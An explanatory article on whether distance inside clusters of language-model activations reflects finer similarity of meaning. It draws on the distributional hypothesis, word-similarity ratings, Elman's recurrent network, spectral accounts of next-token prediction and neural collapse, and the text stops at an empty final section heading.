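# Does distance inside a cluster of language model activations reflect finer similarity of meaning?

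## What it means for nearby activations to be similar in meaning

A large language model represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can measure the distance between two such lists. The lists fall into broad groups, with nouns tending to sit near other nouns, verbs near other verbs, and place names near other place names. The distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics, holds that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Language models learn to predict text almost entirely from contexts, so the hypothesis suggests that distance should track meaning inside these groups as well as between them. Among animal words, for example, "horse" should be nearer to "donkey" than to "squid". Whether it is must be tested, and the result depends a good deal on how one defines "near" and "similar".

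### Tokens, layers and clusters

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It stores one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary. This vector, called the static embedding, is the same wherever the token appears, so "ball" starts from the same vector in a report of a football match and in a novel about a dance.

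The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe this as the standard design for large language models. At each layer the network mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each token's vector. The resulting vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In a model that works from left to right, an activation depends only on the text up to that point, while in an encoder such as the older model BERT it depends on the text on both sides. After a few layers the two uses of "ball" have different vectors. McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, note that even slight differences of this kind help in translation, since French has both *balle* and *ballon*.

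A word type, such as "ball" as an item of vocabulary, has no single activation, because a model produces a separate one for each use of the word in a text. A researcher therefore has to decide how to represent each word before comparing any two. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) covers eight open models with 28 to 42 layers and 3,072 to 5,120 numbers in each activation. In one of their set-ups, Schiekiera and colleagues took 50 web sentences for each of 5,000 nouns and averaged the noun's activations at a given layer. Where a noun split into several tokens, they averaged over those too. They left out layer 0, which holds the static embeddings, because these tend to reflect a word's surface identity more than its behaviour in context. They averaged across sentences because people who rate words for meaning usually see the words alone, so their ratings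 apply to word types.

Researchers often use k-means to find groups among activations. The method starts from k provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The mean of a cluster's vectors is its centroid. In *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, an experiment on the forum LessWrong, k-means with k = 64 divided a million activations from layer 20 of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Six of the 64 clusters, on inspection, held adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical text and drug codes. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) also uses 64 clusters, arranged in 12 larger groups, to cover about 3.9 million tokens from 3,000 documents. Large groups like these are coarse clusters, and a smaller group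 inside one of them is a sub-cluster.

How broad the clusters are depends on k, the number of clusters, which the researcher chooses. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives examples from the output embeddings of OLMoE-1B-7B, the static vectors the model uses to score candidates for the next token. With k = 10, one cluster consists of word stems such as "analys", "correl" and "estim". With k = 1,000, there is a cluster of economic terms, and with k = 5,000, there is one for bees, which also contains "Honey" and the fragment "hone". Meaning varies much more within a cluster of nouns than within a cluster about bees, so a result at one value of k may not hold at another.

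### The distributional hypothesis

The linguist Zellig Harris gave the distributional hypothesis its most exact early form in *Distributional Structure* (1954). He defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, meaning the other elements it occurs with and their positions, and proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". Under this proposal, if word A differs more in meaning from B than from C, A's environments will often differ more from B's than from C's.

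Harris used shared environments to grade similarity of meaning. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* share nearly all their environments, apart from sentences that contain both words, and he counted such pairs as synonyms. *Oculist* and *lawyer* share only some, since people seldom speak of having their eyes examined by a lawyer, and their difference in meaning corresponds roughly to the difference in their environments. Two words that never share an environment belong to different grammatical classes. The same scale therefore covers both the gap between a noun and a verb, which a coarse cluster picks up, and the gap between two professions, which lies inside a cluster. Harris's account thus already predicts that differences in environment within a cluster reflect finer differences in meaning.

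He qualified this claim, though, by denying any one-to-one match between the structure of language and a structure of meaning. He also thought an investigator could only approximate the list of a word's environments. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the *oculist* pair to him, did not believe anyone could establish that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution at all.

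The slogan for the idea, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth's *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (1957). Firth was writing about the word "ass" in phrases like "you silly ass", and by company he meant a word's habitual neighbours, or collocations. Another of his examples compares words within a category. "Cow" habitually occurs with "milk" and "milking", while "lioness" and "tigress" do not, and for Firth this difference alone is enough to separate them in meaning.

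Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, find two distinct and in many ways divergent theories in the writings of Harris and Firth, whom textbooks tend to cite together. Harris looked only at how linguistic elements occur relative to one another. Firth also considered the situation of speech, including who takes part, what objects are present, and what effect the words have. A model that learns from text alone gets Harris's kind of evidence directly, but it gets Firth's wider kind only to the extent that someone has written it down.

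Neither theory is about vectors. Harris distinguished a structure that exists in the language from one that exists in its speakers, and treated the latter as a separate question of fact. Likewise, a structure in the language need not exist in a model trained on it. The usual argument for connecting the two is based on prediction. McClelland and colleagues argue that words that lead to similar predictions come to have similar representations, which lets the network apply what it has learnt about one word to related words. They cite a small network that Jeffrey Elman trained in 1990, whose internal vectors separated nouns from verbs and then formed smaller groups within each. Each word also keeps its own representation, so the network can use what is specific to that word. This argument doesn't establish how much of this finer detail shows up as distance in a modern model with thousands of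 dimensions.

### Similar is not the same as related

A cup and a mug are similar because they are the same sort of thing. A cup and coffee are different sorts of thing that go together, which psychologists call relatedness or association. Word pairs are often both similar and associated. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) compared the strength of association between words with a similarity score based on the WordNet taxonomy. The word pairs came from a large database of free associations, in which people write down the first word a cue brings to mind. The rank correlation was 0.65, but over a tenth of the associated pairs, including refrigerator and food, scored below 0.25 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

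Sets of human word ratings can mislead if they blur similarity with association. Raters for WordSim-353, a widely used set, were asked for "similarity", but the top of their scale was defined as "very closely related", and they were told to count opposites as similar. *Coffee* and *cup* scored 6.8 out of 10, higher than *car* and *train*. To replace this set, Hill and colleagues had 500 native English speakers rate pairs for similarity as opposed to association. In their ratings, *vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8, *muscle* and *bone* 3.65, and *hole* and *agreement* 0.3. The word-vector models of the time did worse on these ratings than on the older sets, chiefly because of pairs that are strongly associated but not alike.

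"Coffee" and "cup" are both concrete nouns, so a coarse cluster of nouns may well contain both. If their activations lie close together, that would support the claim about meaning when judged by ratings like those of WordSim-353, but count against it when judged by ratings like those of SimLex-999. The economic cluster in *The Expert Strikes Back* includes "capitalism", "shortages" and "recession", which share a topic more than a kind. Another cluster in the same paper contains "ghost", "devil", "wizard", "vampire" and "witch", which name things of one kind.

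The amount of context a method uses may affect whether its embeddings reflect similarity or relatedness. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, describe experiments with word2vec, which learns static embeddings from neighbouring words. With a window of two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools; with five, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". However, Hill and colleagues found no evidence that narrower windows made models better at similarity in general. A transformer can use far more context than either window, which is a reason to expect its activations to reflect relatedness but doesn't show how much they do.

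### Distance, cosine and centring

The most familiar measure of distance is Euclidean, the length of the straight line between two points:

d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²]

Cosine similarity ignores length and looks only at the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths:

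cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|)

It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

Choosing cosine or Euclidean distance can change which words count as most similar. Jurafsky and Martin represent words by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near them in Wikipedia, which gives (442, 8, 2) for *cherry*, (5, 1683, 1670) for *digital* and (5, 3982, 3325) for *information*. The cosine is 0.996 between *digital* and *information* and 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*, which seems sensible. But by Euclidean distance, *digital* is closer to *cherry* (about 2,404) than to *information* (about 2,833). *Information* is a frequent word with large counts, so its vector is long and lies far from the other two. Scaling all vectors to length 1 first removes the conflict, because the squared Euclidean distance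 then equals 2 − 2cos and both measures rank pairs in the same order.

One weakness of cosine is that it depends on where the origin is. Activations tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy), so almost any two of them have a high cosine. A common remedy is centring, which subtracts a mean vector from every vector before comparing them. Schiekiera and colleagues subtract the mean over their whole vocabulary. For questions about one cluster, one can also subtract that cluster's own centroid, which can change the cosines considerably.

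Subtracting a cluster's mean can change the cosine similarity between its members, but not the Euclidean distance. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their centroid, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The Euclidean distance is still 2, because shifting both points by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them. Any two distinct vectors have a cosine of −1 after this subtraction, whatever words they represent. In a larger cluster, centred cosines can take many values and reflect how members differ from one another, while uncentred cosines mostly reflect what they share. A study that reports cosines "within a cluster" therefore has to state which mean, if any, it subtracted.

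### The claim, and a test that fails

The claim can now take a precise form. Take one coarse cluster. For every pair of words in it, record the distance between their activations and a human rating of their similarity in meaning. If distance reflects finer meaning, closer pairs should have higher ratings, so the correlation between distance and similarity should be negative. This is the within-cluster correlation: it uses only pairs whose members lie in the same coarse cluster. (With cosine in place of distance the expected sign is positive, since a high cosine means close.)

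It is tempting to correlate distance with similarity over all pairs of words instead, but a strong result there is compatible with no fine structure whatever. Suppose that there are six words, three animals in one cluster and three cities in another, with these invented values:

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Distance | Rated similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, one city | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Same cluster, closest | 2 | 2 | 6 |
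| Same cluster, middle | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Same cluster, farthest | 2 | 4 | 6 |

This arrangement of points is possible in five or more dimensions. Over all 15 pairs, the mean distance is 7.2, the mean similarity is about 3.27, and the correlation between them is about −0.97, close to the minimum of −1. Inside each cluster, however, the correlation is exactly zero. The closest and farthest pairs have the same similarity rating, and the most similar pair is at an intermediate distance. The −0.97 reflects only that animals are far from cities and unlike them, and using ranks barely changes it (about −0.94). The problem is worse with real vocabularies, because with 64 clusters of equal size, fewer than 2% of pairs lie within a cluster.

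Even without the cross-cluster pairs, pooling the clusters can produce a correlation that neither has on its own. Suppose the distances between the cities were 6, 7 and 8 and their similarities 3, 5 and 3, so that the cities formed a looser cluster with less similar members. The correlation within each cluster would still be zero, but the six within-cluster pairs together would give −0.78, because one cluster is both tighter and more homogeneous than the other. The safe procedure is to compute the correlation in each cluster separately and then average the results.

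There are four competing views on whether distance inside a cluster reflects finer similarity of meaning. The first is that a model predicts text better if it makes fine distinctions as well as broad ones, so distance reflects meaning at every scale. The second is that training pulls the members of a class together until the remaining differences between them carry little meaning. The third is that neighbours are close because the same words are likely to come next, whether or not their meanings are alike. The fourth is that the finer meaning is present but lies along particular directions, which a distance computed over thousands of dimensions can easily obscure.

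## The case that distance reflects meaning at every scale

A model trained to predict text does better if it treats words with similar uses similarly but not identically, because hardly any two words have exactly the same use. According to the first of the four views, training therefore arranges activations by degree of similarity, within coarse clusters as well as between them.

### Why prediction rewards fine distinctions

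Language models benefit from treating similar words alike because most phrases are rare. Lee (1997), in *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, cites an estimate that even after 350 million words of English, 14% of the three-word sequences in a new sample will not have appeared before. A model that relied only on phrases from its training text would treat all of these as impossible. But if it represents "candidates" and "nominees" as similar, an example of "grill doctoral nominees" also makes "grill doctoral candidates" more likely. McClelland and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network can apply what it has learnt about "couch" to the infrequent word "settee".

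One can put a number on the opposite pressure, the loss from treating two words as the same. Suppose that two words are equally common, and that a certain continuation follows the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. A model that gives both words the same vector can do no better than predict 0.5 each time. The usual measure of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

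D(q‖r) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / r(y)]

where q is the true distribution over continuations y and r is the predicted one. With logarithms to base 2, the loss here is 0.53 bits each time either word occurs. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, it is only 0.03 bits. A difference in use that is a quarter of the size therefore costs about an eighteenth as much. The loss reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so separating the words always helps a little, but the gain from the finest distinctions is very small.

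This shows that a model should tell the words apart, but not how far apart their activations should be. In its last step, a language model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of the activation with that candidate's output vector. Two activations that are close together must produce nearly the same scores, so words that call for very different predictions can't be close at that layer. But two activations could also be far apart and give identical scores, if they differ only along directions that don't affect any score. The view must therefore also assume that training leaves little distance along those directions.

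### Elman's network and its limits

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990), which McClelland and colleagues cite, describes an early test using a small network that read one word at a time and predicted the next. The network had 150 hidden units and another 150 that held a copy of the previous hidden state, so earlier words could influence later predictions. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words by filling in templates such as human–eat–food, which can give "woman eat sandwich". The sentences ran together without breaks and totaled over 27,000 words. The vocabulary was 29 words, in thirteen classes of nouns and verbs. The network received each word as a string of 31 digits, all 0 except for a 1 in a position unique to that word, so all the words started equally far apart.

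After six passes through this text, Elman compared the network's predictions with how often each word actually came next. The average cosine between the two was 0.916. He then stopped training, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden state at every word. He averaged these states for each of the 29 words and used hierarchical clustering to arrange the averages in a tree, where similar vectors join at low branches and similar groups join higher up.

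Below the main split between verbs and nouns, the verbs divided into those that always take an object, those that never do, and those that sometimes do. Among the nouns, animate things separated from inanimate ones, then humans from animals, and then large animals such as "dragon" and "monster" from small ones such as "cat" and "mouse". The inanimate nouns included a group of breakable things ("plate", "glass") and a group of foods ("bread", "cookie"). The network had no information about the size of a dragon, but in the templates dragons and monsters smash plates and eat people, while cats and mice do neither. Elman described the hierarchy as "soft" because some categories were far apart and others had less distinct boundaries, as the graded view predicts.

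In a footnote, Elman passed on Tony Plate's warning that averaging could produce such a tree even in a network that had learnt nothing. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their average hidden states will be alike with or without learning. Elman therefore also clustered the hidden states for all the individual occurrences. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly lay together, as did those at the end. The branch for "girl" was arranged similarly.

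This satisfied the check that Plate had proposed, but it doesn't remove the worry entirely. An untrained network also receives the same input each time a word occurs, so its hidden states might group by word as well. Clustering the states of an untrained copy would be a more direct control. Elman also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", that was not in the training data, and ran the new text through the network without further training. "Zog" took the position in the tree that "man" had held. Elman compared this to the way people guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the words around it. The network had learnt nothing about "zog" itself, so the result also shows that a word's average position can come entirely from its context.

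The experiment shows that word order is enough to produce nested classes, without labels or any similarity built into the inputs. It can't show that distance still reflects meaning within the smallest classes, because the program chose at random among the words of a class. Words such as "boy" and "girl" therefore have the same distribution apart from chance, and the network had no finer difference to learn. The network also didn't have to compress its representations, since it had 150 hidden units for 29 words.

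A network trained on a toy grammar is also weak evidence about meaning in any fuller sense. Elman pointed out that nothing in the training connected the words to the world. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained the same kind of network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a small set of rules for which symbol may follow which. Clusters of the network's hidden states encoded the information about the path through the grammar that was relevant to prediction. The strings had no meaning, so such clusters can reflect shared use alone. The third of the four views develops this objection.

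### How far down differences in use go

Natural text doesn't come from templates, and the classes in it need not stop at any fixed level. Pereira, Tishby and Lee (1993), in *Distributional Clustering of English Words*, developed a way to divide nouns into ever finer groups according to the verbs that take them as direct objects. Lee's thesis describes the method in detail. Each noun x becomes a probability distribution over verbs: of all the times it appears as an object, how often is the verb "fire", how often "buy", and so on. The centroid of each cluster c is a weighted average of such distributions. A noun belongs to every cluster to some degree, with probability

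P(c|x) = exp(−β d(x, c)) / Zₓ

where d(x, c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the noun's distribution from the centroid, and Zₓ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The number β controls how much the distances count. When it is close to zero, distance hardly matters and one cluster is enough for all the nouns. The algorithm raises β gradually. At each stage it makes a slightly altered copy of every centroid, then recalculates the memberships and centroids until they settle. Usually each centroid and its copy move back together, but at certain critical values of β they move apart and the cluster splits in two. Finer splits need a higher β, and Lee notes that β behaves like a sample size, because a high value amounts to trusting the observed counts more.

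In their first experiment, the researchers took the 64 nouns that most often appeared as objects of "fire" in Associated Press news reports from 1988 and described each by its distribution over 2,147 verbs. The first split separated weapons from people who lose their jobs. Because the descriptions used all the nouns' verbs, not only "fire", this split reflects a general difference in how people write about guns and employees. The second split divided the weapons into projectiles and the things that shoot them, with "rocket" close to both centroids. It was less sharp than the first, and Lee suggests that the text may have contained too few contexts to distinguish the two groups. The researchers named the senses themselves, since the algorithm returns only groups of nouns.

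A second experiment tests more directly whether the grading goes "all the way down". The researchers took the 1,000 most frequent nouns from 44 million words of the same news reports, fitted clusters to 756,721 verb–object pairs and kept back 81,240 pairs as a test. As the number of clusters grew, the fit to the first set of pairs kept improving, but the fit to the test pairs improved only up to 206 clusters and then got worse. That is an average of about five nouns per cluster, though the memberships overlap. Real differences in use therefore continue down to groups of a few nouns. At least with this amount of text, further splits mostly fitted accidents of the sample.

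The clusters also helped with verb–noun pairs missing from the training text. The researchers deleted every occurrence of 104 pairs from the text, then used the clusters to judge which of two verbs was more likely to take the noun. The improvement over older methods was largest where the less common verb was the right answer. Those methods rely on the overall frequency of the verbs, so they are bound to be wrong in such cases and are easy to improve on. Still, the clusters could improve on them only because similar nouns share verbs.

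These findings come from studying English text, without any neural network, so we still need a reason to think that a network trained on such text would reproduce the same structure in the distances between its vectors.

### From a table of next words to a geometry

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, offer such a reason. Their account begins with a table, the support matrix S, that has a row for every word in the vocabulary and a column for every distinct context in the training text. A context is the sequence of words up to some point. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context, however often, and 0 if it never does.

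The next step is to centre the table by subtracting each column's mean from its entries. Suppose the vocabulary were just "dog", "cat", "run" and "walk". The context "she fed the" might allow "dog" and "cat", so its column is (1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). "The barking" might allow only "dog", so its column changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). As with activations, centring leaves only the contrasts between words.

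A standard technique called singular value decomposition then rewrites the centred matrix as a sum of components. Each component k has a score for every word, u_k[z], a score for every context, v_k[j], and a positive weight σ_k, its singular value. Every entry of the centred matrix is a sum over components:

S̃[z, j] = Σ σ_k u_k[z] v_k[j]

Components with large singular values account for most of the pattern in the table, and those with small ones fill in the details.

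A model never builds this table, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that training to predict the next word leads it to the same components. They rely on an earlier mathematical result about an idealised model after very long training. In that model, the output vector for word z has the coordinate √σ_k u_k[z] on component k, and the vector for context j has the coordinate √σ_k v_k[j]. This holds up to a rotation and an overall scale, neither of which affects the ranking of distances. The squared distance between two words is then

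d(z, z′)² = Σ σ_k (u_k[z] − u_k[z′])²

and the same formula with v in place of u gives the distance between two contexts. The context vectors correspond to a language model's last-layer activations. A small penalty on the length of the vectors supplies the premise missing earlier, because under such a penalty it is wasteful to have distance along directions that affect no prediction.

The formula supports a qualified version of the graded view. All components add to the distance, even those for the finest details. But each counts in proportion to its singular value, so the details contribute less than the main contrasts.

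Single components rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis put words in the same class if their scores on the first few components have the same signs. Each additional component can split each existing class in two, so p components allow up to 2ᵖ classes. They tried this on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, reduced to 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Words with positive scores on the first two components were verbs. Of these, the ones with a positive score on the third were in the past tense and the ones with a negative score were in the present tense. The fifth component separated forms ending in "-ing" from the other present-tense verbs.

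K-means, which works by distance, also recovered past-tense verbs and proper names when applied to the first five components. In a reduced set of Wikipedia articles, sign combinations produced classes of months, numbers and units. Contexts also formed classes, and those ending in phrases like "want to" or "have to" had the same signs as the verbs that can follow them. A context's position therefore reflects what is likely to come next as well as the words it contains.

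Most of the classes in these small datasets were grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the short contexts and limited data. They report richer classes in the word vectors of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They judged all these classes by looking at the highest-scoring words. They did not compare distances within any class with human ratings, so the evidence is stronger for nested classes than for a graded ordering of the words within them.

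### A worked example with four words

The arithmetic is easy to follow with four words and invented similarities. Let each word have similarity 1 with itself, let "dog" and "cat" have similarity 0.6, and likewise "run" and "walk", and let every noun–verb pair have 0.1:

| | dog | cat | run | walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cat | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| run | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
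| walk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern of scores that comes out unchanged, except in size, when one multiplies it by the table. The change in size is its eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation follows that pattern. There are four:

| Pattern (dog, cat, run, walk) | What it captures | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | What all four words share | 1.8 |
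| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Noun against verb | 1.4 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | "Dog" against "cat" | 0.4 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | "Run" against "walk" | 0.4 |

For example, the row for "dog" gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4 for the second pattern. If the similarities are the dot products of trained word vectors, these eigenvalues serve as the singular values σ_k in the formula for distance. Centring removes the shared pattern, leaving eigenvalues that total 2.2. The contrast between nouns and verbs accounts for 64% of that total, and each contrast within a pair accounts for 18%.

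The squared distance between "dog" and "cat" is 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, and all of it comes from the third pattern. The squared distance between "dog" and "run" is 1.8, of which 1.4 comes from the noun–verb contrast. So distance inside the noun cluster measures only the fine distinction. But a method that kept just the largest pattern after centring would put "dog" and "cat" at the same point.

Adding a third noun, "wolf", lets us rank distances within the noun cluster. Suppose its similarity is 0.8 to "dog", 0.6 to "cat" and 0.1 to the verbs. The contrast between "dog" and "wolf" then has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, half that of "dog" against "cat" in the original table. The squared distance from "dog" is 0.4 to "wolf" and 0.8 to "cat", so the more similar word is closer. More generally, if two words have similarity s and each other word is equally similar to both, the contrast between them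 has eigenvalue 1 − s. Finer distinctions therefore have less variance, and noise or unrelated variation can hide them more easily.

### Why coarse distinctions come first

The same weights affect the order of learning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis adapt an older analysis of simple linear networks, in which each component grows separately. If s is the strength a component has reached at time t and σ is its final strength, then

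ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

While s is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2σ, and it levels off as it approaches σ. A component therefore stays close to zero for most of this time and then appears rather suddenly. If s starts very small, the delay before the component appears is proportional to 1/σ.

In the four-word example, the contrasts within each pair (σ = 0.4) should thus take about 3.5 times as long to appear as the noun–verb contrast (σ = 1.4). With a starting strength of e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth, the noun–verb contrast reaches half its final strength at time 5.8 and the within-pair contrasts at time 18.9. At time 10, the model would separate nouns from verbs almost perfectly, while the difference between "dog" and "cat" would have less than 0.1% of its final strength. Someone who measured distances then would wrongly conclude that training collapses the members of a class together.

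Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed this kind of order in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sentences such as "The organism that has green leaves is…", each completed with the name of a plant or an animal. By the 20th pass through the data, its predictions distinguished animals from plants. Narrower groups, such as things that live in water and things that reproduce with pollen, emerged between the 40th and 200th passes.

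The order of learning depends on the singular values, though, and a broad distinction in meaning doesn't always have a large one. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also analyze a case where some classes have R times as many examples as others. The singular value is √R for contrasts among the common classes, √((R + 1)/2) for the contrast between common and rare classes, and 1 for contrasts among the rare classes. With R = 10, these are about 3.16, 2.35 and 1, so a network should learn to tell the common classes apart before it learns the broader division between common and rare.

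They found a similar pattern in a network trained on handwritten digits. It learned to separate two digits with 100 examples each before it separated two with 10 each. In their analysis, giving examples of the rare classes more weight made all the contrasts appear together. For words, this suggests that a fine distinction between two common nouns might be represented more strongly than a broad one between rare nouns. Distance inside a cluster could then depend on frequency as well as similarity of meaning.

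### What the theory assumes, and the middle layers

Much of the account concerns an idealised model in which training chooses the vector for every context freely, whereas a real transformer computes all of them with the same weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis list how transformers fit into their framework as an open question. The result about the final geometry also assumes very long training. The centred matrix stands in for a more complicated one, a substitution proved only in symmetric cases and supported by experiments elsewhere. The analysis of learning order uses squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, but the larger components were still learned first in their simulations with cross-entropy.

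The account also assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. Current models have only a few thousand dimensions, while their vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that a model with too few dimensions keeps the components with the largest singular values, and a small simulation with three dimensions was consistent with this. If so, the model would lose the finest distinctions in meaning first, and distance would reflect meaning only down to some scale.

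The support matrix leaves out some differences in degree because it records only whether a word can follow a context. If two contexts allow exactly the same next words, their columns are identical, and the formula puts their vectors at the same point even if the probabilities differ greatly. In practice, a large corpus with long contexts contains few exact matches. But similarity in the theory still depends on how many continuations two contexts share. The clusters of Pereira and colleagues used frequencies, so they could reflect differences that this matrix can't.

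For large models, the biggest gap in the argument is the middle layers. The theory describes the output vectors of words and the activations of the last layer, where distance directly affects the scores for the next token. Middle-layer activations affect those scores only after many more layers have transformed them. Those layers can enlarge a small difference or shrink a large one, so a model could predict equally well whether "dog" and "cat" were close together or far apart in the middle layers. Elman's network doesn't fill this gap because it had a single hidden layer, which fed straight into the output.

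Middle-layer activations can also help predict tokens after the next one. In a transformer, later positions can draw on the activation at "dog", perhaps to predict "barked" a sentence later. This is some reason to expect a model to retain details of a word's meaning that aren't needed to predict the very next word, but not to expect it to arrange them by overall distance. Testing whether distance reflects these details requires measurements on real activations, for instance by running k-means again inside the clusters found in a model such as Qwen.

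## The case that little meaning is left inside a cluster

The second of the four views is that training pulls the members of each class together until the differences between them carry little meaning. The main evidence is that something very similar happens in image classifiers.

### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho trained 480 image classifiers on seven standard datasets, using three network designs and a range of learning rates. Such a classifier turns each image into an activation at its last layer, then scores each label by the dot product of that activation with the label's weight vector, much as a language model scores candidates for the next token. Papyan and colleagues kept training well past zero training error, the point at which the correct label has the highest score for every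 training image, and measured how the activations changed.

They observed four changes, which they named neural collapse. Activations of images with the same label converge toward their mean. The label means become equally far from the overall mean and from each other. Each label's weight vector comes to point in the same direction as that label's mean. The classifier ends up picking the label whose mean is nearest to the image's activation.

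To measure the shrinkage within labels, they compared two kinds of spread. Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their own label's mean, and Σ_B is the covariance of the label means around the overall mean. With C labels, the measure is

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which plays the part of division. The result is roughly the spread within labels divided by the spread between them. It fell during training and kept falling long after the training error had reached zero.

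Training continues to change the model after every answer is right because it reduces the loss, which depends on how far the correct label's score is ahead. With two labels and a lead of m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The answer is correct whether the lead is 1 or 5, but the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.007, so training keeps widening the lead.

This explains why the scores keep growing, but not why the activations converge. Theorists usually explain the convergence with an idealised model like Zhao and Thrampoulidis's, in which training can adjust each activation freely, subject to a small penalty on its length. The only property of an image that affects its loss is then its label, so the activations of all images with the same label are solutions to the same minimisation problem. For given weight vectors, that problem has exactly one solution, so all these activations converge to it.

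If the labels were parts of speech such as "noun" and "verb", full collapse would give "horse", "donkey" and "squid" the same vector, so the distances between them would all be zero. Full collapse would also make every label equally far from every other. In a collapsed classifier of animals and vehicles, for example, cats are as far from dogs as from trucks.

Real networks only approach this state, and shrinkage alone doesn't remove meaning. If every distance in a cluster became a thousand times smaller, the within-cluster correlation would stay the same. The view is therefore right only if the remaining differences are mostly noise, as well as small. Collapse may also be weaker on new data, and researchers often measure a language model's activations on text the model hasn't seen. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran,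 2022) found that collapse doesn't appear on test images.

### Next tokens as labels

A language model's training labels are next tokens, not parts of speech, so the label at "dog" in "the dog barked" is "barked". Collapse would therefore bring together contexts that come before the same token, even if those contexts end in different words. Complete collapse would also eliminate coarse clusters at the last layer, because labels that are all equally far apart can't form groups.

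*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers normally expect collapse, and language modelling breaks all of them. One is that the labels outnumber the dimensions by at most one, because no larger set of points can be equally far apart. A language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions. Another is that all labels are equally common. In TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that Zhao and Thrampoulidis also used, the average token has 16,000 examples, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.

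A third condition is that near-identical inputs have the same label. Over half of the sequences in TinyStories start with "Once upon a time", but a comma comes next in only about three-quarters of these. The activation after "time" is the same in every case, so it can't lie at both the mean for commas and the mean for some other token. Finally, training must continue past zero error, whereas most language models go through their training text no more than a few times.

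To see how far collapse gets anyway, Wu and Papyan trained small transformers on TinyStories, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters and 29,233 tokens as labels. For each pair of tokens c and c′, they calculated

V(c, c′) = (σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖⁴)

where μ_c is the mean of the activations that precede token c, and σ_c² is their average squared distance from it. The average of V fell sharply as the models became larger, more with width than with depth, and it fell further with more training. Models with lower values also predicted new text better. The means spread out more evenly, but some pairs of tokens remained much closer than others. Wu and Papyan considered full collapse highly improbable in this setting.

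The fourth power in the formula makes the trend hard to interpret. Doubling the length of every vector multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator by 16, so V drops to a quarter even though the arrangement of the points is the same. Wu and Papyan report that the means get longer as models become wider and train for longer, which could account for part of the fall in V.

### How much variation remains

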